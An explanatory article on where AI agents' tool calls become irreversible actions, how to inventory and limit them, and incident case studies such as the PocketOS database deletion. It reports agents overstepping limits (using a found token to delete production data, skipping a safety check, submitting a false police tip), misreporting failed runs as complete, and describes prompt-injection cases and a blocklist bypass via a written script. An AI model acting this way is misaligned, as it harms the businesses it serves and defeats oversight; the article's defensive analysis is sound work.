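# Where AI Agents' Output Becomes Irreversible Action, and Where to Require Confirmation

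## How does a model's text turn into an action?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let its output cause actions. Without tools, a language model only produces text. If a customer writes that a parcel never came, the model can apologise or explain how refunds work. If it also has access to the shop's payment account, it can trigger the refund. Businesses and individuals now use agents to write and run code, manage files, send email, move money and occasionally operate equipment. Most of what agents do is easy to correct, but nobody can unsend a letter that the customer has read or restore a deleted database that has no backup.

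Ordinary software turns a model's text into action. The *harness* is the program that runs the model, passes its requests to other software and returns the results. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, are well-known examples. In *How tool use works*, Anthropic describes the arrangement as a contract in which the model emits a structured request, other code carries it out, and the model never runs anything by itself. Every action has a *commit point*, the step at which an agent's output changes something outside the agent.

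### A refund, step by step

Suppose a shop takes card payments through Stripe and uses an agent to answer its customers. A customer reports a lost parcel. The harness sends the model this message and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, description and arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists refunds for lost orders as an example of such a tool.

The model answers with a *tool call*, which is structured text that names an operation and its arguments for other software to execute. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the fields as an identifier, the tool's name and the input. Here the name might be "create refund", and the input the payment number and the amount, 1000. Stripe counts in the currency's smallest unit, so 1000 means ten dollars, and a request that leaves out the amount refunds the whole payment. A small mistake in the text can therefore cost a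 lot of money, but until other software executes the call, the text can be deleted without any money moving.

The harness then parses the call, picking out the operation and its arguments and finding the matching code. This is the natural place for a *confirmation*, a pause in which a person must approve an action before it happens. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* gives an example in which the harness stops before the refund call and ends the run without a refund unless the person answers yes. Other deployments replace the person with an *automated reviewer*, a second model that allows or blocks each proposed action.

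Next the request has to reach Stripe. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering outside services' tools to agents, and Stripe runs its own MCP server. The request carries a credential, which Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes as either a login that the account holder grants to the agent's software for 14 days or a key that the shop creates for the agent and restricts to certain permissions. Stripe can check that the credential allows refunds, but not whether this customer is owed one.

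OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, illustrates the gap with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The rules may allow the vendor and the amount, but nobody gave the agent the job of entering into contracts.

If the credential passes, Stripe creates the refund, and this is the commit point. Stripe draws on the shop's balance and submits the refund to the customer's bank or card issuer, and the customer sees a credit about five to ten business days later.

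| Step | What exists so far | How to stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the call | Text | Discard it |
| The harness parses it and may ask a person | Text | Decline |
| Stripe checks the credential | Text and a permission | Refuse the request |
| Stripe creates the refund (commit point) | A refund against the shop's balance | Cancel, for some card refunds and briefly |
| The bank or card issuer processes it | Money on its way | Charge the customer again |
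| The customer receives the credit | Money in the customer's account | Charge the customer again |

The *undo window* is the time after a commit point during which someone can still restore the earlier state. For the refund, this window is short and closes days before the customer sees any money. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* says some card refunds can be cancelled for "a short period of time". It also gives a limit of 30 minutes from creation, but in a paragraph that opens with test accounts, so a shop should check the figure before relying on it. Card refunds can be cancelled only in the Dashboard, Stripe's website for account holders, so an agent that works through the programming interface can create a refund but cannot cancel it.

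After that, the shop has to make a new charge to recover the money, according to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*. This is *compensation*, a further action that makes up for an effect without erasing it. The customer still sees a refund and then a new charge, and may well object to the charge. *Reversibility* is how fully someone can restore the state before an action, how much effort or money that takes, and who can do it. A person using the Dashboard can fully reverse the refund for a few minutes, after which the shop can only compensate for it.

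### When the commit point lies away from the call

In the refund, the call and the commit point are close together, but they are often further apart. When a coding agent saves a file, the save is harmless if an earlier version exists. But many teams set their servers to publish whatever arrives in a certain place. Saving a file there starts a deployment, and customers are using the new code minutes later, even though the agent never called a tool named "deploy". An agent that queues an email for nine the next morning makes its last call the evening before, and the email is sent when nobody is watching the agent. Refunds can also be delayed. If the shop's balance is too low, Stripe holds a card refund for up to 45 days, and it goes through once the money is there.

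OpenAI recommends that an agent able to propose code changes should not automatically be able to deploy them. These proposals are usually pull requests, which are suggested edits to shared code that somebody else still has to accept.

Some tools run before the application can intervene. Anthropic offers versions of web search and code execution that run on its own servers. It notes that execution is usually complete by the time the application receives any record of the call, so a confirmation step in the application would usually come too late.

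One call can also contain several commit points, because many agents write short programs instead of single requests. A program may place an order and update two records. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines what happens when such a program fails halfway. The study sampled 200 candidate episodes from runs of ten models in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In 145 of them, database records showed that some writes had taken effect before the failure. In 30 of the 143 cases with a clear outcome, the agent's attempt to recover did harm that remained at the end of the run (24.6% after weighting for how the sample was drawn). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. The rest deleted user data or made a wrong first write, such as an order for the wrong product.

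The model's text may change before it runs. A command for a shell, the program that runs typed commands, passes through several pieces of software that each interpret it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, replayed 47,828 shell calls from the Windows machines of six developers at one company and compared what arrived with what the model had written. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. About 2.5% of all the shell calls in the sample changed at some point. Most of the altered Bash calls had lost backslashes, and in 80.7% of those the wrong action ran without any reported error. On Linux, commands arrived as written wherever the harness gave them directly to the shell, including all 161,214 calls in one set.

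A person who confirms an action by approving the text on the screen approves what the model wrote, but on some systems the computer runs something else. The agent's own report afterwards isn't a reliable check either. On tasks that Yang and colleagues built to trigger this mismatch, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed.

### How far the harm can spread

An agent's *reach* is all the data, systems and destinations it can read, change or send to. The support agent's reach might include every customer record, the refund function and outgoing mail. Its *blast radius* is smaller, covering only the harm still possible under the enforced limits. If the shop's software caps refunds at 50 dollars each and 20 a day, a faulty agent can still give away 1,000 dollars a day and paste one customer's address into a letter to another. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome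 the agent can produce before another independent decision is needed. If a bookkeeper reviews the refunds once a week, that is 7,000 dollars in refunds, plus whatever the letters have disclosed.

OpenAI, whose guide defines these three terms, warns against looking only at the last step. Requiring approval before an agent sends a message restricts what it can send, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, and they may leak through another permitted route.

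*Oversight latency* is the time between a harmful action and someone stopping the agent, including the time it takes to notice the harm and decide what to do. If the agent issues bad refunds on Monday, and the bookkeeper spots them on Friday and needs an hour to have it shut off, the latency is four days and an hour. Shutting off the agent requires both ending its run and revoking its credentials. Ending the run may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking the credentials does not halt work already under way.

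Unwanted actions can come from attackers as well as from model errors. In *prompt injection*, an attacker tries to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. For example, a customer's attachment might contain an instruction to refund ten other orders. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* counts these attacks among the main new risks of agents because they aim to trigger costly actions the model would not otherwise take.

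### How common are irreversible actions?

The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API that thousands of customers use to build on Anthropic's models. A Claude model classified each call using the instructions and conversation around it. By these ratings, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones.

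The researchers measured timing in a separate source, Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions. They timed each turn from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, which is enough time for a great many tool calls, and then fell somewhat.

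The 0.8% is probably right to within an order of magnitude for this traffic, and I would not lean on it harder than that.

The rating model had access to the conversation but not the customer's systems, so a saved file that triggers a deployment would be rated reversible. Runs with hundreds of small file edits also take up much of a sample of calls, which lowers the share rated irreversible. Simulated actions raise that share. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades its models ordered took place, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were tests. The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because manual checks found that the model sometimes reported a person where there was none. The figure also covers all calls, so the share for irreversible calls may differ.

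The data come from a single provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expected risky and highly autonomous uses to become more common. Newer figures suggest growth, though they count tools and activity rather than irreversible calls. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 public MCP tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Tools that change something rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. However, Stein measured usage by downloads, which reflect what developers install rather than how often agents call it, and most of these tools do moderately consequential tasks like editing files. Action tools can therefore make up most downloads even though only a tiny share of actions are irreversible.

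*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) uses a narrower category, destructive tools, which an agent could use to permanently erase or overwrite data, send messages, transfer money or run arbitrary commands. A rule-based search flagged 1,995 of 16,711 MCP tools as possibly destructive, but in 40 repositories whose tools the researchers listed in full, it had missed 83% of the destructive ones. A server can label its own tools as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the MCP specification treats these labels as advisory, so they do not solve the problem.

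Use of coding agents is also growing. In a later report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic said the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. If the number of calls doubles and the same proportion lead to irreversible actions, the number of irreversible actions also doubles.

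In Anthropic's sample, the 0.8% of actions that were irreversible came to roughly 8,000. At that rate, a company whose agents make a million calls a day would have about that many every day. If each call in a run has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action in *n* calls is 1 − 0.992ⁿ, which is about 55% for 100 calls and 91% for 300. In practice, the rate depends on the agent's task. An agent that edits code in an isolated copy may go weeks without an irreversible action, while one that answers customers by email takes one with every reply.

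## How do you list everything an agent can set in motion?

Security engineers use *threat modelling* to work out what could go wrong in a system, how bad it would be and what would contain the damage. For an agent, the result can be a table with one row for each way its output can take effect. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to begin with what they want to protect, such as customers' data, and to decide early which actions the agent should never take. It also advises them to describe the system as it actually runs, because design documents simplify. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* adds that the description should cover the agent's memory and the points where a person must approve something.

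### The procedure

1. List the agent's tools, the credentials behind them and the destinations they can contact. Record what each credential permits, whatever the tool's name suggests. OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, and OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a tool meant for reading a database whose account can also change and delete records. It also warns of tools that developers tried out, dropped and never removed. Check the destinations by attempting a connection. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's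 models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

2. Trace each path from untrusted input to an outside effect. Untrusted input is any text that a stranger could have written, such as an email, an attachment, a web page or a tool's response. Tool descriptions count too, because the software that connects agents to MCP servers accepts the descriptions without verification, as *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) points out. Follow the path until you reach something that would stop a harmful action even if the text had fooled the model.

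3. Find the commit point on each path. It may come after the agent's last call, so check what other software does with the result.

4. For each commit point, write down the worst completed effect, how to undo it and who can do that, the undo window, who would notice, and which independent limit applies. Pillar Security's *Irreversible Agent Actions Without Rollback Path*, an entry in a security vendor's risk framework, recommends testing the undo routes as well. A backup that nobody has ever restored may not work.

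5. Repeat this when a tool changes. A connector that can only read today may gain a way to write after an update, and OpenAI recommends blocking any new action until the tool's owner has reviewed it. Some MCP servers update automatically, so somebody has to compare the current tool list with the recorded one.

A limit is independent if it holds even when the agent is wrong or under an attacker's control. A sentence in the agent's instructions isn't independent, and neither is a rule that the agent can edit. OpenAI treats a reviewing model as advisory, meaning it can flag doubtful cases but should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

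Microsoft recommends ranking risks by impact alone and using likelihood only to choose the response. The usual method multiplies impact by likelihood, but Microsoft objects that a failure that occurs once in a million interactions can occur thousands of times a day in a global product. This argument is weaker for a small company, because a shop whose agent answers 200 emails a day would see such a failure about once in 14 years. But a loss that would close the business still belongs at the top of the table.

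### Why would an agent take a harmful path?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which an automated reviewer checks a coding agent's riskier actions. Anthropic designed the setting around four causes of dangerous actions.

Agents take actions their users would not want for four reasons. *Overeager* agents understand what the user wants but go further than the user would approve. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. *Honest mistakes* happen when an agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. When one user wrote "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name,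 though it might have belonged to somebody else. The third cause is prompt injection, and the fourth is *misalignment*, in which the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

You can find the openings for prompt injection by tracing paths from untrusted input. But an overeager, mistaken or misaligned agent can start a harmful path with any tool it has, even without hostile text.

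Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, illustrate this with a calendar agent with three tools, for listing events, changing them and sending email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The user agrees to move the meeting, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and every tool worked as intended.

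To find such cases in advance, Doshi et al. adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation and other high-risk fields that works backwards from losses. The team lists everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it, and asks what each of them values. In the example, the colleagues value prompt notice of changes and the user values privacy. The team then turns each value into a possible loss and looks for behaviour that would cause it. Anyone filling in the table can use this as a second pass, working back from the harm to the tools.

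OpenAI describes a case of overeagerness in which an invoice agent tries to renew a lapsing subscription. It says an employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask somebody, and conventional software would stop because the renewal matches none of its rules. An agent may instead infer that the renewal supports its task and attempt the payment. The agent's reach includes the payment system, and its blast radius includes the renewal because the spending limits permit it. If nobody else has to approve new commitments, the maximum completed effect is a contract that binds the company.

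### What STRIDE and OWASP contribute

OpenAI recommends using established checklists, including STRIDE, to find failures. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise, and elevation of privilege means gaining rights beyond one's own. An engineer checks each part of a system and each flow of data for all six. For an email that asks for a refund, the engineer might ask whether the sender is really the customer and whether the log would show who ordered the payment.

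Researchers have had to reinterpret STRIDE's categories for language models. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) treats elevation of privilege as jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to ignore its rules. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) splits tampering in two, because an attacker's data can enter where the harness assembles the prompt or where it dispatches tool calls, and different software guards each place. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare system into eight zones of trust and treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path. It assumes flows within a zone are secure, which is risky for agents because two tools in the same zone can do harm together.

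STRIDE works well for the separate parts of a deployment, such as the database or the mail server. The security firm Bishop Fox argues that it fits agents less well because it assumes fixed roles, whereas an agent behaves like a user, a service and a data pipeline at once. STRIDE also focuses on attackers, so it would probably miss the calendar agent's email. It has no category for time either, so a refund that the shop can still cancel would get the same entry as one that it can't.

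OWASP defines *excessive agency* as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the model to go wrong, including accidents. The root causes it names are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Its example is an assistant that summarises a person's email. The developer chose a mail tool that can also send, and a malicious message tricks the agent into forwarding private information to an attacker. Any of three changes would prevent this: a tool that can only read, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send". Limiting the number of messages per hour would only reduce the damage.

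The first two changes take little effort, and an inventory shows where to make them. The vendor Fidelis Security describes a support bot that is meant to look up orders but can also issue refunds because its access token permits them.

OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), links most of the list's ten categories to incidents, including leaked credentials that let agents work far outside their intended scope, poisoned memory that changes behaviour long after the original conversation, and polished explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions. In the announcement of the older list's 2026 edition (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says excessive agency now ranks third, and that expert judgment and incident records agree on it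 more clearly than on any other risk. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in that ranking.

These lists help a team think of failures, but a company can't use them to find out which of its own tools can move money. OWASP asks for human approval of "high-impact actions" but doesn't give a scale for impact, and its entry on excessive agency doesn't cover undo windows. The Pillar Security entry treats an action that can't be undone as a risk in itself. Its example is an agent that misreads a cleanup task because of a poisoned support ticket and deletes customer records that have no backup.

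### Commit points that are easy to miss

A shell appears in a tool list as one item, but it can run any command the computer accepts. Blocking dangerous commands helps less than it seems to. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server with two tools. One writes files, and the other runs commands but rejects any that contain a forbidden word, such as the command for deleting files. An attacker can have the agent write the forbidden command into a file and then run the file. The filter allows this because the command that runs the file contains no forbidden word.

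Browsers give agents an equally broad range of actions. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a made-up eyewitness account through the police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The notification went to a spam folder. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew of the tip until the company found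 it in its logs on September 28, 72 days later.

Credentials in files let an agent do more than its list of tools shows. The agent that deleted a database at the software company PocketOS used a credential it had found in a file. An inventory should therefore include a search for passwords and tokens in every file the agent can read. Programs such as GitLeaks, which Zha and colleagues ran on source code before showing it to a model, can find many of them.

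Fetching a web page can send information out, because the request goes to a server that somebody else may control and the page's address can carry text. If an agent adds a customer's phone number to the address, the server's owner has the number as soon as the request arrives. Anthropic's tests of auto mode included credentials hidden in web addresses. The software company Augment Code describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a hidden instruction to send out internal files without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and Fidelis Security found no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the fix.

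Automation in other systems can turn a minor edit into a commit point, as when saving a file starts a deployment. In a shop, marking an order as "returned" may cause a different program to refund it. The agent's tool list shows only "update order", and whoever set up the automatic refund may not know that an agent now edits that field. To find such links, someone has to check the automation rules in the system that receives the edit.

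Some agents delegate parts of a task to *subagents*, which are agents with their own conversations. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be. Anthropic notes that a task the user never requested therefore looks fully authorised to the subagent, and Anthropic's auto mode checks the task before delegating it. The main agent's inventory should include everything its subagents can do.

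Tools that are harmless alone can also be harmful in combination. Zha and colleagues built a program that searches for harmful chains of tools and ran it on 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. It produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, 8,422 of which involved more than one tool. The researchers tested 20 of the chains in an isolated environment, and 19 worked. In none of those 19 did running only the last tool produce the harmful effect, so reviewing each tool separately would have missed them.

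One chain uses a browser tool that can open pages, click and upload files. The agent opens an attacker's page, clicks its file-selection button and uploads a private file from the user's computer. The vendor at first considered the problem out of scope but fixed upload handling about two weeks later.

Twenty chains are a small sample, and the 8,422 reports are mostly untested. But the program examined only chains within a single server, so the study did not count the combinations open to an agent connected to, say, a mailbox, a bank and a file store. An earlier study, *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), tested individual tools and confirmed that 1,062 of 12,230 (8.7%) had a capability that an attacker could use in a harmful chain.

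### A worked inventory

Suppose the shop from the refund example lets its support agent handle the accounts too. The agent now has ten tools. A bookkeeper checks the accounts every Friday, and a contractor looks after the computers. All the limits are hypothetical.

| Tool | Commit point | Worst completed effect | Undo route and owner | Undo window | Who would notice | Independent limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
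| Search orders and customers | None by itself | Every customer's record is in the conversation, where other tools can send it out | None needed until data leaves | Not applicable | Nobody | Account can only read, and only these records |
| Read the support inbox | The message changes to "read" | Staff overlook a complaint; hidden instructions reach the agent | Mark as unread (support staff) | Until the customer gives up | The customer | None |
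| Send email | The mail server accepts the message | The customer list goes to a stranger | None; apologise (owner) | None | The recipient, perhaps | 100 messages a day |
| Issue a refund | Stripe creates the refund | $7,000 in wrong refunds in a week | Cancel some card refunds, then charge again (bookkeeper) | Minutes, for some card refunds | Bookkeeper, on Friday | $50 each, 20 a day |
| Change a customer's address | The database saves it | Parcels go to the wrong person | Restore the old address from the change log (support staff) | Until the next parcel leaves | The customer, days later | None |
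| Send a replacement parcel | The courier collects it at 4 p.m. | Goods go to someone who never ordered | Cancel the parcel (warehouse) | Until 4 p.m. | Warehouse staff | One per order |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The accounts program saves them | Later payments go to the wrong account | Re-enter the old details (bookkeeper) | Until the next payment | The supplier, weeks later | None |
| Pay a supplier | The bank accepts the transfer | $14,000 paid wrongly in a week | Ask the bank or the recipient to return it (owner) | Uncertain, possibly none | Bookkeeper, on Friday | $2,000 a day, set at the bank |
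| Fetch a web page | The request leaves the shop's network | Customer data reaches an attacker's server | None | None | Nobody | None |
| Run scripts on spreadsheets (shell) | Depends on the command | Loss or theft of anything the computer can reach | Restore files from last night's backup (contractor) | 30 days for files, none for leaked data | Whoever next opens the file | None |

Wrong refunds and supplier payments, which involve the largest sums, can cost at most 21,000 dollars between two Fridays. Leaks of customer data have no comparable limit, because a single email could contain the whole customer list. The web page tool has no limit, no way to undo a leak and nobody to notice one, though it looks like the least dangerous of the ten. The shop could close some of these gaps without adding an approval step. It could let the agent fetch pages only from its suppliers and couriers, and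 it could replace the shell with a tool that only calculates spreadsheet totals.

Combinations of tools take longer to check, because ten tools form 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered chains of three. Doshi and colleagues propose labeling every tool with what it can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output can be trusted. The shop can then focus on pairs in which private data could flow into a tool that sends something out, or a stranger's text could lead to a change.

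An agent that can both edit a supplier's bank details and pay invoices can be tricked into paying a fraudster. The fraudster emails an invoice in a real supplier's name with a note that the company has changed banks. The agent updates the details, a change anyone could reverse if nothing followed it, and then pays the invoice. The accounts program allows payments only to suppliers on file, but this rule doesn't independently limit the agent because the agent can edit that file. The payment would fail if the bank kept its own list of approved accounts that only the owner could change.

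### Can the list ever be complete?

A careful person could probably list every direct effect of the first nine tools in the shop, but not of a shell, because it can run programs that the agent has just written, and those programs can write others. Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, implies that no general method can determine from a program's text everything it will do. Lists of dangerous commands also fail in practice. When a user switches on auto mode, Anthropic cancels earlier permissions that would let the agent run arbitrary code, and it concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

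OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools where possible. If an agent only needs to write a file, they should give it a tool for writing files. Doshi and colleagues likewise restrict their method to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to say precisely what safe behaviour would be for a general-purpose agent. Such limits suit the shop but not a coding agent, which has to run programs to do its job. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample.

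You can also list what the agent can affect instead of what it can run. A shell accepts countless commands, but none of them can delete the order database without an account that has permission to do so. OWASP therefore recommends authorizing actions in the downstream system by checking every request against a security policy, a principle known as *complete mediation*. OpenAI similarly advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, payment systems should enforce the spending threshold, and network controls should block unapproved destinations.

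OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that has to fix a bug. The code contains hidden instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent is allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but these limits keep anything harmful from reaching customers, without anyone having to list the commands the agent might type.

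This second kind of list can be complete only under conditions that many deployments don't meet. The agent's computer must hold no stray credentials, and its network must allow only known destinations. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass controls elsewhere. The company must also know the real configuration, which Anthropic and its partner did not know during their security tests.

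Limits enforced at the resource can check an amount or a destination, but usually not a purpose. The payment system would need information about the agent's task to stop the subscription renewal. So OpenAI recommends credentials that are valid for one task and expire soon afterwards.

The other gap is resources that belong to somebody else. A company can put limits on its own bank account and database, but not on a police department's tip form. An agent with an unrestricted browser can reach commit points on any public website, and the owners of those sites have no reason to expect an agent. Until someone restricts which sites the agent can contact, the entry under "independent limit" has to be "none".

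## Can changes to code, data and servers be undone?

People can undo most changes to software if an earlier copy survives where the same mistake can't affect it. Code usually has such a copy because programmers routinely record its history. Databases often have one too, but some owners learned what their backups covered only after an agent had deleted the original.

### Where the earlier copy comes from

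Programmers keep code in *version control*, most often with a program called Git, which stores every version that somebody records. If an agent breaks a file, anyone on the team can bring back the last recorded version. Anthropic relies on this in auto mode, which lets an agent edit files inside a project without a check by the automated reviewer, because people can look through the edits later. But Git can't restore work that nobody recorded, or files that programmers usually keep out of it, such as local databases and lists of passwords.

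Servers are easy to replace when a team keeps the instructions for building them. If a new release breaks a website, the team can *redeploy*, which means publishing the previous version again. But redeploying doesn't restore any customer data the faulty release changed while it was live.

Data therefore needs its own copies. Railway, which hosts other companies' apps and databases, lets customers schedule backups. According to Railway's *Backups*, it keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. A customer with only daily backups can lose up to 24 hours of orders and has less than a week to notice a problem. Railway also offers *point-in-time recovery*, which archives every change to a database so the customer can restore it to the moment just before a mistake.

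*Soft deletion* hides data immediately but erases it only after a delay. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes how Railway's dashboard gives customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. If someone deletes a database at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours end at 5 p.m. on Sunday, possibly before anyone is back at work.

### What defeats recovery

A backup is little use if one action can delete it along with the original. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of a 124-billion-dollar Australian fund, and the copies in Google's other regions did not prevent the loss. The fund still had its data because it also kept a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). Google was at fault, and no AI agent was involved. In May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account, which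 took Railway offline. Backups are therefore safest under a different account, preferably at a different company.

A team can't rely on version history to undo changes if somebody rewrites that history. A *force-push* is a Git command that replaces the team's shared history with the sender's version, and Anthropic's auto mode treats it as a cause of irreversible loss. A colleague's computer may still hold the old history, but only by chance.

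Some changes create copies that the owner can't delete. If an agent publishes a package, a bundle of code for other programs to download, the publisher can withdraw it but can't remove it from computers that already have it. Similarly, changing a leaked password or revoking a leaked token stops further use but doesn't undo what someone has already done with it.

Restoring a backup also removes the good work done since it was made, so the longer an error goes unnoticed, the more work the team has to give up or enter again. Replit, a service for building apps by chatting with an AI agent, saves checkpoints of each project. According to Replit, a checkpoint includes the files, the conversation and the contents of the database, so rolling back discards anything newer in all three. On Railway, restoring a backup also removes any newer backups, so a customer who chooses one that is too old can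 lose a better copy.

### What owners believed and what worked

Agents caused three of the four deletions in the table, those at PocketOS, SaaStr and DataTalks.Club. In the fourth, the Railway customer did not say who or what ran the command.

| Case | Commit point | Believed undo route | Actual undo route | Missing limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway deletes the storage volume | A three-month-old backup | Railway's own copies | A token confined to the test environment; a delay before deletion |
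| SaaStr, July 2025 | The live database runs the agent's commands | None, according to Replit's agent | Replit's rollback | A separate database for development |
| DataTalks.Club, March 2026 | Amazon's cloud service deletes the database | Not reported | Amazon restores it | Deletion protection |
| A Railway customer, 2026 | The database runs a command that erases its tables | Railway's disaster backups | None at Railway; the customer tries to rebuild the data from the database's log | Backups of the customer's own |

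### PocketOS: nine seconds and two days

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, is the fullest account of its data loss. On April 24, 2026, an agent running in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in *staging*, the company's test copy of its systems.

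The agent found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's identifier. Railway checked the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database.

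This took nine seconds by Crane's count. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production, and that Crane was at his computer watching it happen. He did not understand what he had seen until texts arrived saying that systems were down.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's documentation had warned of this, but Crane had not known. The newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving at their counters. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe also kept billing some newer clients who had no account in the restored database.

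More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It restored the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Getting the case to the right person had taken most of two days. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), a Railway spokeswoman attributes much of that delay to a support engineer who thought somebody else was already handling the case.

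Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, writes that PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer and that the deletion made PocketOS's ordinary backups "look unavailable", but he doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

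Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane complained that Railway's tokens have no scopes, so each one gives access to everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers four levels of access and that this token had the broadest, which covers a whole account. The security vendor Mondoo says both are partly right. A token limited to staging could not have reached the live volume, so PocketOS had a safer option. But Railway had no way to issue a token that could manage domains but not delete volumes. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of access level obvious.

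Cooper described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted a fully permission API token". Information Age reports that when critics made a similar point, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it".

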